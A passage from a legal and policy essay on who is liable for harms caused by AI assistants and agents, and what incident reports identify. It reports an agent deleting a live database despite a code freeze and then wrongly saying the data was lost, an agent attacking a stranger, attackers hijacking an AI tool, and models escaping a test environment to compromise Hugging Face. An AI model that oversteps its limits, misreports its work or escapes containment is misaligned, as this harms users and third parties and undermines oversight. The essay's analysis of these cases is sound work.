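OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers instead of giving users a copy, changes it often, and generates a different answer for each user. That looks more like giving advice than selling a product, and the law generally judges advisers by whether they took reasonable care. A court would also have difficulty judging whether the design was defective, because it needs to examine the version that harmed the user, which may have existed for only a week.

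This objection is much weaker in the EU, because the recitals treat software supplied as a service as a product, and the articles on updates and control allow for products that change. The American reply has to rely on the reasons for strict liability. Millions of people receive the same software, they can't inspect it, and the supplier is best placed to find faults and spread the cost of injuries. These reasons apply at least as strongly to a hosted assistant as to a kettle. Constant change arguably strengthens the case, because a firm that can alter its product overnight can fix faults just as quickly. The short life of each version matters less if the firm has to keep copies.

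The more serious difficulty is that a chatbot's output is information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *VI v Krone-Verlag* that a newspaper containing inaccurate health advice was not a defective product. Its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader had a toxic skin reaction. Under the new directive's recitals, information is not a product. B could argue that a wrong dose on a screen is no different from a wrong number in a newspaper.

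That argument should probably fail. The newspaper printed a sentence that a person had written, whereas B's software produces a dose from a customer's details, and the claim is about how it does so. The software is more like a faulty glucose meter, which also harms people by showing them a wrong number. But the recitals do not define the boundary between a file's content and software's behaviour, and courts may set it in different places.

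Conway's distinction between the app and the ideas within it raises the same problem. The distinction helped Garcia because she could point to missing age checks. The pharmacy customer would have to attribute the overdose to a missing feature, such as a limit on doses or a referral to a pharmacist, because the recommended dose is itself content.

In a recent lawsuit with similar facts, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they accuse ChatGPT of effectively practising medicine without a licence. In American law, breaking a safety statute can count as negligence in itself. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists eight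 cases from the coordination motion, and four of them use a theory of that kind, which can succeed whether or not ChatGPT is a product.

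## Deployments and operators as the unit

A claim that a company broke a safety law or acted carelessly doesn't depend on whether its chatbot is a product, but it requires a company to sue. The operator, C in the pharmacy case, is the company a customer can usually see.

An operator is different from a deployment. C might run two assistants on B's software, one on its website that advises customers about doses and one that helps staff reorder stock. Those are two deployments with one operator. If C sold its online pharmacy to a competitor, the website assistant could carry on unchanged under a new operator.

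The case for naming the deployment is that harm depends on the setting as well as the software. Suppose the model behind both assistants outputs twice the correct dose of a blood thinner. The stock assistant could contain that fault for years without hurting anyone. On the website, a pharmacist who read the answers first would probably notice the error, but a customer at home probably wouldn't. A report that named only the weights would omit this difference.

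The case for naming the operator is more practical. C has an address, a bank account and probably insurance, and it remains the same company after it replaces its prompt, model and supplier. Naming C also gives the customer what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity, a link from the AI's action to the party the AI acts for. The approach fails when nobody knows who the operator is, as was initially the case with the matplotlib agent.

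| Question | Deployment | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider identify it? | Roughly, by giving the website, the date and what the service was for | Usually, from the website's terms or a company register |
| Does it stay the same? | Its purpose may, while the software behind it changes | Yes, unless it merges or closes |
| Does changing it change the behaviour? | A pharmacist's check prevents harm even if the model's answers stay the same | Not by itself, since a new owner could run an identical assistant |
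| Can someone fix it? | C can restrict the service or withdraw it | C's managers can change how it buys, tests and supervises AI |
| Is there a party able to pay? | Not the deployment, but it leads to C | Usually, though a small operator may need insurance |

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that someone who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer included a link to the airline's bereavement page, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduced fare within a week of booking the first flight. Air Canada refused, although an employee later admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words".

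In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, including what its chatbot said. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website".

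Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means giving misleading information without reasonable care to someone who reasonably relies on it and suffers a loss as a result. Air Canada pointed out that the correct policy was on another page. Rivers wrote that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that should have cost C$979.48, so the damages were C$650.88. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

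The ruling carries little legal weight. Hedley (2024), in a message to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, considered it a milestone but also an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools.

The ruling also leaves open almost every question about the chatbot's supplier. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot. Moffatt used it 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may not have contained a large language model. No supplier took part in the case, and Rivers did not need to decide whether one would owe a duty to the airline's customers or whether Air Canada could recover the C$812.02 from it.

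Rivers also did not identify the precautions that the airline should have taken. He did not need to, because the chatbot had contradicted the airline's published policy. The required precautions would matter in the pharmacy case if C had tested its assistant thoroughly and a wrong dose had still got through, because C could then argue that it had taken reasonable care.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

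The main economic argument for choosing between A, B and C comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which argues that the law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. The law can often do this by charging the cost of an accident to the party that could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent.

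A well-known American judgment of 1947, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, uses a similar comparison to decide whether one party was careless. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose customers ask C's assistant 500,000 dosing questions a year, and a fault would cause one serious overdose per 100,000 questions. If each overdose does €80,000 of harm, the expected harm is 5 × €80,000, or €400,000 a year. The table gives hypothetical annual costs of preventing three such faults.

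| Fault | Cost to A | Cost to B | Cost to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C's prompt removes the warning | €2 million to train the model to warn regardless of its instructions | €30,000 to put the warning in code that a prompt can't override | €5,000 to test the prompt before using it |
| B's fine-tune ignores the patient's age | No practical way, because A never sees the fine-tune | €25,000 to add patients of different ages to its tests | €120,000 for pharmacists to test every release |
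| A's model learned an outdated dosing table | €150,000 to find and correct it | €60,000 to check doses against a current reference | €120,000 for pharmacists to test every release |

On these figures, C is responsible for the prompt because C can prevent the harm more cheaply than B, by testing. B could also prevent it for much less than €400,000, so a court might find B careless too. B is responsible for the fine-tune because B is the one who can prevent harm from it more cheaply.

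The third fault is harder to assign. A caused it, but B can prevent it for less than half of what A would pay. However, A's correction would protect every product built on its model, while B's check would protect only B's product. If three firms in B's position each spent €60,000, they would spend €180,000 in total, more than A would alone. Which firm can prevent the fault most cheaply therefore depends on whether the court considers one product or all the products that use the model.

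Some precautions work against all three faults. Suppose B installed a limit that blocked any dose above the recommended maximum, and it stopped four fifths of overdoses. If all three faults were present, the expected harm would be €1.2 million a year and the limit would prevent €960,000 of it. It would also stop some overdoses from faults that nobody had discovered. This is a reason to put at least some liability on firms close to the customer, because they know that a number on the screen is a dose and can check it against the maximum.

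The argument is more useful for setting rules in advance than for deciding who pays after an accident. To find who could have prevented an overdose most cheaply, a court first has to know what caused it, and the customer may be unable to show that. In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed a less demanding test, which places liability on the party in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison. C would often meet that test for the decision to offer dosing advice at all, because it chose the service and knew that no pharmacist was checking the answers. B would be a better choice for faults in software that it sells to many pharmacies.

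### Operators that can't inspect the model

C can't examine A's training data, and would probably learn little from A's weights if it had them. Making C pay for a fault in the base model may therefore seem unfair and ineffective.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, addresses this objection in two model bills for American states. The first, a product liability bill (Future of Life Institute, 2026), would classify the most advanced models as products and their developers as manufacturers, on the stated ground that liability should match the ability to test and safeguard the underlying model. The developer would cease to be the manufacturer only if someone else altered the model substantially and, according to the institute's summary, unforeseeably. B's clinical fine-tune would probably not relieve A of liability, since a firm that sells a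 general-purpose model can expect others to specialise it. Distributors and deployers could still be jointly liable, with shares based on what each contributed to the harm.

The second bill is stricter and narrower. According to the Future of Life Institute, it would make frontier developers liable for catastrophic harms without proof of negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. It would presumably not cover a single overdose.

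But C can find out whether a model gives bad advice without inspecting the model itself. C can submit a thousand dosing questions, have a pharmacist mark the answers and repeat the test after each update. It can also block questions about children. These measures will miss rare faults, and for those C has to rely on contracts, insurance and recourse.

A contract could require B to share its test results, give notice of updates and cover C's losses from a bad fine-tune. A pharmacy chain with hundreds of shops may be able to negotiate this, but an independent pharmacy will probably have to accept B's standard terms. Both model bills would void some contracts between businesses. The product liability bill would void those that shift a frontier developer's liability onto others, and the strict liability bill, as summarised by the Future of Life Institute, would void those that force others to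 indemnify the developer. These rules would help B more than C, because A is the only frontier developer in the supply chain and B signed A's terms.

Insurance can pay the customer when C can't. An insurer that covers hundreds of pharmacies also sees more accidents than any one pharmacy does, so it can charge more for assistants that lack a dose limit. But insurers don't have to offer this cover. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

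C can recover from its suppliers most easily where A or B counts as a manufacturer, as both may under EU law. Otherwise C has to prove that B was careless, and B will answer that C's prompt caused the overdose. C holds the prompt and B holds the fine-tune, so neither can test the combination alone. A contract term giving C access to the exact version of the fine-tune after an accident might therefore be more useful than a promise of compensation C can't enforce.

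### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. Users describe the app they want, and the agent writes the code and runs it on Replit's servers. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything without permission. According to his posts on X, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it.

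Replit and Lemkin were both operators to some extent, because each controlled part of what happened. Replit supplied the scaffolding and decided which commands the agent could run. Lemkin chose the task, put real data in the app and gave the instructions. The deployment is easier to name. It was Replit's agent working on Lemkin's app with access to live data. A report in those terms would warn other users even if no one had settled who the operator was.

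Liability depends more on who could have prevented the deletion. Lemkin could have kept the real data elsewhere, but he had already told the agent to stop, which was the precaution the service seemed to offer. The freeze was only text in a conversation, and Replit could make it a technical limit for every customer at once. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code.

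This means Replit could have prevented the data loss more easily than Lemkin, even if Lemkin was the operator. That would be true even if the underlying model generally tended to ignore instructions, because separate databases would have protected the data in that case too. The agent's own explanation was that it had "panicked", which is poor evidence of the cause.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026) reported that the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. According to Futurism, Binance's investigation found months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool, which belonged to Binance. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security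 executive Ori Segal argued that the hijacking of Binance's own tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

An operator is normally both responsible for a system and in control of it. In the hijacking, Binance had deployed the tool, but the attackers controlled it during the theft. If whoever controlled the tool at the moment of harm counted as its operator, the operator would have been the thieves, whom no customer could sue. It makes more sense to treat Binance as the operator, because it chose to run the tool and could decide what the tool had access to.

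That doesn't automatically make Binance liable in negligence. The thieves acted deliberately, and courts in many countries hesitate to hold one party liable for another's deliberate crime. They are more willing to do so when the crime was foreseeable and the defendant had a duty to guard against it. An exchange that holds other people's money will struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen theft.

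The easiest precaution may have been to limit the tool's access or to require a person's approval for sensitive steps. If the attackers exploited a weakness in the tool's underlying model, the model's developer should also be told, since the same attack might work on other companies' tools. An incident report would therefore need to name the deployment and its permissions as well as Binance. A report containing only "Binance, hacked by North Korea" would be accurate but would give other exchanges no reason to check their AI tools.

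### California's AB 316

Air Canada's argument would now fail in California under a statute, AB 316. The bill passed its final Assembly vote 78 to 0, and the state recorded it as law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026.

Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, as reproduced by Public.Law, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The three verbs cover A, B and C respectively, so none of them could blame the assistant as if it were an independent person. The statute defines AI broadly enough to include a bare model, a finished assistant or an agent, and the claimant doesn't have to choose between them.

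Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The ban creates no new liability, so the customer must still prove carelessness, a defective product or some other wrong. Another subsection lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. Senators amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify its effect on defences and evidence (California Legislature analysis, 2025).

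C can therefore argue that B's fine-tune caused the overdose, and B can argue that C's prompt did. Either can also argue that no reasonable firm could have foreseen the answer. This foreseeability argument is close to the defence the law forbids, because "nobody could have predicted what the model would do" describes much the same event as "the model did it on its own". Courts will have to decide how much of the banned defence remains available as an argument about foreseeability.

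AB 316 has its clearest effect when every firm in the chain behaved reasonably and each would like to blame the AI. It bars that defense, but the claimant still loses without proof that at least one firm did something wrong. When several firms are at fault, Srinivasan suggests that legislators could choose among joint liability for the whole amount, liability in proportion to fault, and the presumption against the developer of the coordinating agent.

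### The SAFE AI Act draft

Members of the US Congress have proposed going further by making developers liable for what their models do. In *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, Wu (2026) reported in October on Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would help third parties sue developers.

A more detailed proposal followed in the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined on 19 November 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) focuses on safety frameworks, incident reporting and government oversight of frontier developers. It describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws, so AB 316 could presumably continue alongside it. According to Targeted News Service, the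 sponsors released the text on 2 December as a discussion draft, a version for comment before a bill is formally introduced.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. They consider it the strongest of three current frontier AI proposals in Congress and the only one with support from both parties, though Maloy is its only Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

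This liability rule suits the attack on Scott Shambaugh better than any existing law discussed so far. Shambaugh was a stranger to the agent, and its operator denied ordering the attack. If the denial is true, the model's developer would be liable, and Shambaugh wouldn't need to show that the developer could have foreseen a hostile blog post. However, the operator had switched between several companies' models, so Shambaugh would still have to identify the weights that produced the post before he could hold a developer liable.

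The other cases test the meaning of "unintended" and "third party". Lemkin didn't intend the deletion, but was the agent's user and may not be a third party. Binance's customers were outsiders, but the thieves intended what the tool did. The pharmacy's customer is a third party in relation to A but a user in relation to C. The overdose is unintended in a different sense from an attack, because the assistant was doing the job C gave it and did it badly. If the rule covered all such mistakes, A would be insuring every business that used its model, including those that used it carelessly. A narrower rule, limited to actions that neither the user nor the operator requested, would leave the overdose to negligence and product liability law.

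### Regulating the company instead of the model

Safety rules can also attach to a company before any harm occurs. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The usual alternative imposes duties on a developer when one of its models passes a threshold, such as an amount of training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead base the duties on a feature of the company, such as its annual spending on AI research and development, and the duties would cover the company's work as a whole.

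One reason is that the properties of models are unstable. Developers have found ways to improve a model that add little to its training compute, so a compute threshold that captured the most capable models one year may miss them the next. Another is that many risks come from how a company behaves. For example, thieves may steal its model weights, or its staff may rely on a powerful model that it never releases. A spending threshold would also spare small firms that could cross a compute threshold as computing became cheaper.

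The two Grok incidents support part of this argument. xAI's process for changing prompts failed repeatedly, and the company attributed the July failure first to the model and then to a software update. A duty to control changes would have applied in each case, whichever layer was at fault.

Critics object that spending is a poor measure of danger. A small company might build a hazardous model cheaply by copying methods published by larger ones, or by fine-tuning a model that anyone can download. A large company might meet the threshold while doing mostly harmless research. Companies could also divide their spending among subsidiaries, although a rule can count affiliated firms together. California's SB 53 combines the two approaches by placing its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model above a compute threshold and, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million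 in annual revenue.

In the pharmacy case, an entity-based rule would probably cover A and exclude B and C. A regulator could require A to investigate complaints about its model and keep old versions, which would help the customer if the dosing table was at fault. The rule wouldn't cover B's fine-tune, however dangerous it was, because B doesn't spend enough to qualify.

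## What incident databases and mandatory reports identify

An authority can investigate the pharmacy overdose only if somebody reports it, and the investigation will usually start with whatever is named in the report. Companies send mandatory reports to an authority, which generally keeps them confidential. Public databases rely mostly on news coverage, and anyone can search them.

### Databases and forms compared

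The AI Incident Database, as quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. "Alleged" is accurate because an editor working from a news story can't check what caused the harm. The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also accepts events that only might have caused harm, provided they became public. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses the OECD's own definition of an incident and finds cases by scanning reputable news media.

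All three depend heavily on what journalists can find out. A journalist reporting the overdose would name C, might name B, and would probably never learn which version of A's model was running.

Classifying the entries afterwards doesn't recover the missing detail. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, but Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of them to every entry. The Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme records the type of technology and the technical cause, and marks each label as "known" or "potential". It could group the overdose with other failures of language models, but not with other failures of A's model.

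Forms that companies fill in can collect more information. The OECD's reporting framework has 29 criteria and puts more weight on how people were using the system than on its parts. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, have proposed a mandatory report that would include system cards, model cards and datasheets. The European Commission has written two forms, one for high-risk AI systems and one for the most advanced general-purpose models. Sidhu and colleagues also offer a template.

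In the table, "if reported" means the detail appears only if the news source mentioned it. A dash means Sidhu and colleagues mention no such field in their comparison.

| Record | Model version | Modifier | Prompt | Memory | Deployment | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | If reported | If reported | If reported | If reported | If reported | Usually named, as the alleged deployer |
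| AIAAIC Repository | If reported | If reported | If reported | If reported | If reported | Usually named |
| OECD monitor | If reported | If reported | If reported | If reported | If reported | If reported |
| OECD framework | – | – | – | – | Yes, including autonomy and links to other systems | – |
| CSET proposal | Through model cards | – | – | – | Yes, as context | – |
| EU high-risk form (draft) | Software version of the product only | No | No | No | Intended purpose only | A tick-box for the type of user |
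| EU general-purpose model form | Yes | No | In the later analysis of causes, as an input | Possibly, as an input | Partly, in the chain of events | No |
| Sidhu and colleagues' template | Yes, and compulsory | No | No | No | Yes, including tools and autonomy | Only if the operator files the report |

The two EU forms and Sidhu and colleagues' template all lack a field for a firm like B, which fine-tuned someone else's model. The template does let the reporter repeat the whole block of questions for each system that contributed, so it would suit the overdose that arose between three firms' agents better than a form with room for one product.

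The databases are best at identifying the operator, and the company forms the version. Someone can connect a news story about C with a confidential report about A's model only if they know that C's assistant runs on that model, and neither record has to include that fact.

### The pharmacy case on the EU form

The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* is a draft from September 2025. Suppose B fills it in as the assistant's "provider", the AI Act's term for the firm that develops a system and puts it on the market.

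| Field | What B could enter |
|---|---|
| EU database registration ID | The assistant's registration number |
| System name | B's product name, which C's customers may never have seen |
| Description and intended purpose | Answers customers' questions about medicines |
| Model | "Pharmacy edition" |
| Catalogue or reference number | B's sales code, if it has one |
| Serial number | Nothing, because a hosted service has no individual units |
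| Lot or batch number | Nothing |
| Software version | 4.2 |
| Firmware version | Nothing |
| Estimated number of users affected | One, or everyone who asked about that medicine |
| Operator at the time of the incident | A tick beside "Professional user", with no space for C's name |

The "Model" field sits beside the catalogue number and seems to mean a product model rather than an AI model. The form was probably adapted from one for physical devices, since it still uses "manufacturer" instead of the AI Act's term "provider" in the field for when that party realised that it had to report.

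On this form, the assistant is the same product before and after C edits its prompt. Two pharmacy chains with completely different prompts would be running the same product, release 4.2. A report on another company's hospital software, built on the same base model, would have no entries in common with B's report.

B can add more in free text, in a box for what went wrong, the effects and the likely cause, and in a later section for its conclusions about root causes. A conscientious firm would name the base model there, describe its own fine-tune and attach C's prompt if C had shared it. But an authority could find every report that involved A's model only if each reporter had mentioned the model and used the same name for it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* lists early warning of harmful patterns as the first purpose of these reports, but the form's fixed fields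 are poorly suited to finding a pattern below the level of the product.

This form also might never apply to the overdose. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, meaning certain regulated products and listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. According to the draft guidance, if the assistant is a medical device, B has to report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73. B would report the injury under the separate rules for medical devices. If the assistant is neither a medical device nor in another high-risk category, Article 73 doesn't cover it.

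The form also appears to be still a draft. The consultation on it ran until 7 November 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), and public sources show no final version since.

Meanwhile the dates have moved. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act and postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. The law firm Cooley gives its official number as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and says that it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The new dates, as set out in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, are:

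- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in products that EU safety law already regulates

Article 73 may have formally applied since August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as covering the bulk of the high-risk duties in Chapter III of the Act, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. But the test for what counts as high-risk is in Chapter III, so B would probably have nothing to report under Article 73 until the later dates.

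### Who has to report

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under Article 73, the provider reports such an incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. The provider has 15 days from becoming aware of it, 10 if someone died, and two if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or was a "widespread infringement" affecting people in several countries. The European Commission's draft guidance counts a condition that requires a hospital stay as serious harm to health, so the overdose qualifies.

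The guidance treats the system as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. B could often determine within a day whether the whole assistant meets this test, long before knowing whether the prompt, the code or the weights were at fault. This is an advantage of making the system the unit of a first report.

If C, the operator, identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform B, the provider, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities. Under the guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If B doesn't answer within 24 hours, C takes over B's obligations.

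Article 73 also bars the provider from investigating in a way that alters the system and might affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless it tells the authorities first. Under the guidance, such alterations include configuration changes and edits to log files. Deleting a line from the system prompt would presumably count. But this duty falls on the provider, and the prompt belongs to C, which could delete the line before calling B.

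#### General-purpose models

If A's model carries systemic risk, Article 55 separately requires A to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. However, the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, as the Commission acknowledges in the draft guidance, so the duty for models relies on a definition written for the products that contain them.

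The missing detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code, A would have 15 days to report after learning that its model was involved in serious harm to someone's health. The limit is 10 days for a death, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

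The first report has to name the model, the harm, the victims and the chain of events, and describe any material showing the model's involvement. It does not need a root cause analysis, which A adds later, including the outputs that led to the harm and "the inputs used". A submits a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* dates the Commission's form for these reports to 4 November 2025. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out that the form has no field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final.

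Under the code's glossary, one model may have many versions, including versions fine-tuned for different purposes and versions with different tools, and "model" refers to whichever versions are relevant. A report about "the model involved" could therefore be very precise, or it could give only the name on A's website if A interpreted the glossary loosely.

A may never hear about the overdose. The code deals with this by having developers tell modifiers, other downstream firms and users how to report incidents to the developers. But B is far below the one-third compute threshold, so it has no duty of its own under Article 55.

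#### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Sidhu and colleagues set out the four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or removes them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
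3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Only the fourth kind can be reportable before anyone is harmed. A developer normally has 15 days to report, but must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

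New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition. An earlier version would have applied only above very high levels of harm, such as death or serious injury to 100 people or a billion dollars in damage. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, shorten the deadline to 72 hours and take effect at the start of 2027.

| Law | Who files | Unit it presupposes | Would the overdose count? |
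|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | B, or C if B doesn't respond | A high-risk AI system | Only if the assistant is high-risk and not a medical device |
| AI Act, Article 55 | A | A general-purpose model with systemic risk | Probably, if A's model is in that class and A learns that it was involved |
| California's SB 53 | A, if it is a frontier developer | A frontier developer and its frontier models | No |
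| New York's RAISE Act | A, if it is a frontier developer | The same as in California | No |

There may well be no report of the overdose under any AI law. Any report under Article 73 would come from the firm closest to the harm and identify a product, while any report under Article 55 would come from a firm two steps away and identify a model. The American laws name both a company and its models, but they concern disasters and loss of control, not bad advice to one customer.

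### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The largest test of these rules so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models left their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed this publicly the same month. Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* reports that two models were involved.

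OpenAI also reported the incident to the AI Office, published a technical report and allowed an outside investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. The obvious legal basis for telling the AI Office is Article 55(1)(c), which applies to providers of models with systemic risk, but their account doesn't say that OpenAI cited it. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of press coverage, describes OpenAI's disclosure of documents as voluntary. A company that reports voluntarily hasn't conceded that it would have to report next time.

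#### The dispute over harm

OpenAI may not have had to report the intrusion, partly because none of the harms on the Act's list clearly occurred. Fischer and Presta note that the intrusion did not lead to death or injury, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property.

The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, and the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers five days to report a serious breach. But the guidelines aren't binding, and a voluntary code can't add a fifth harm to the four in the Act's definition. The intrusion was arguably reportable if the Commission is entitled to interpret that definition broadly, but it probably wasn't if only the listed harms count.

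#### The dispute over the model

The other argument is about whether the law covers unreleased models. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the duties in Article 55 of the EU AI Act begin once a model is on the market, and OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it had never released. If the law covers only released models, the intrusion may have come from something that doesn't legally count as a model.

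In *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, Zhang Ying argues that the EU AI Act leaves it unclear whether the reporting duty covers a model during testing, however dangerous the model is. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. It defines a provider as a firm that places a model on the market under its own name, which means first making the model available in the EU.

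There are at least three replies:

- Recital 115 of the Act, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*, calls for a report when "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident. Development largely happens before release, although a recital carries less weight than an article.
- The research model may not have been a separate model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that continues to train its own model still has the same model. If OpenAI had built the research model by training a released one further, the duty might follow it into the laboratory.
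- Law360 counted two models. If the other one was on the market, its involvement might be enough, because the code's deadlines depend on whether the developer's model was involved and not on whether it was mainly to blame.

The second and third replies depend on facts about the models' origins and release that OpenAI is best placed to know. An outsider can't tell whether the report was mandatory without first knowing what it should have identified.

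*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. That seems fair, because the law depends on a model's release status. The same intrusion by the same company could fall inside or outside Article 55 depending on a product launch decision that made no difference to Hugging Face.

An unreleased frontier model can count under California's law, because the law's list of incidents doesn't mention release. But the law requires death or bodily injury for loss of control to count, and a material increase in catastrophic risk for deception to count. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the American definition.

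#### What the Commission asked

The AI Office gained its powers to enforce these rules in August 2026. Zhang reports that by 29 August it had sent a first round of information requests focused on systemic risk to more than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

In October, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said that the AI Office had sent requests for information about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Such requests are a milder step than a finding that anyone broke the law. Bot Mutiny links the requests to the Hugging Face incident and to one in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The two companies had already supplied documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls this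 an investigation and notes doubt over whether the Act covers models that escape from tests.

The questions became more specific in November. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where in the EU they had effects, and how the two companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

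Most of these questions are about the companies. A count of incidents can cover several models, and a change in security practice also applies to models that don't exist yet. Although Article 55 attaches the duty to a model, the Commission needed information about the developer to prevent another incident.

#### Two other OpenAI cases

In September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report after its agents took over a disused German wiki. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, notes that the Commission didn't say which provision the report was filed under, and that the event is hard to fit into any of the EU AI Act's four harms.

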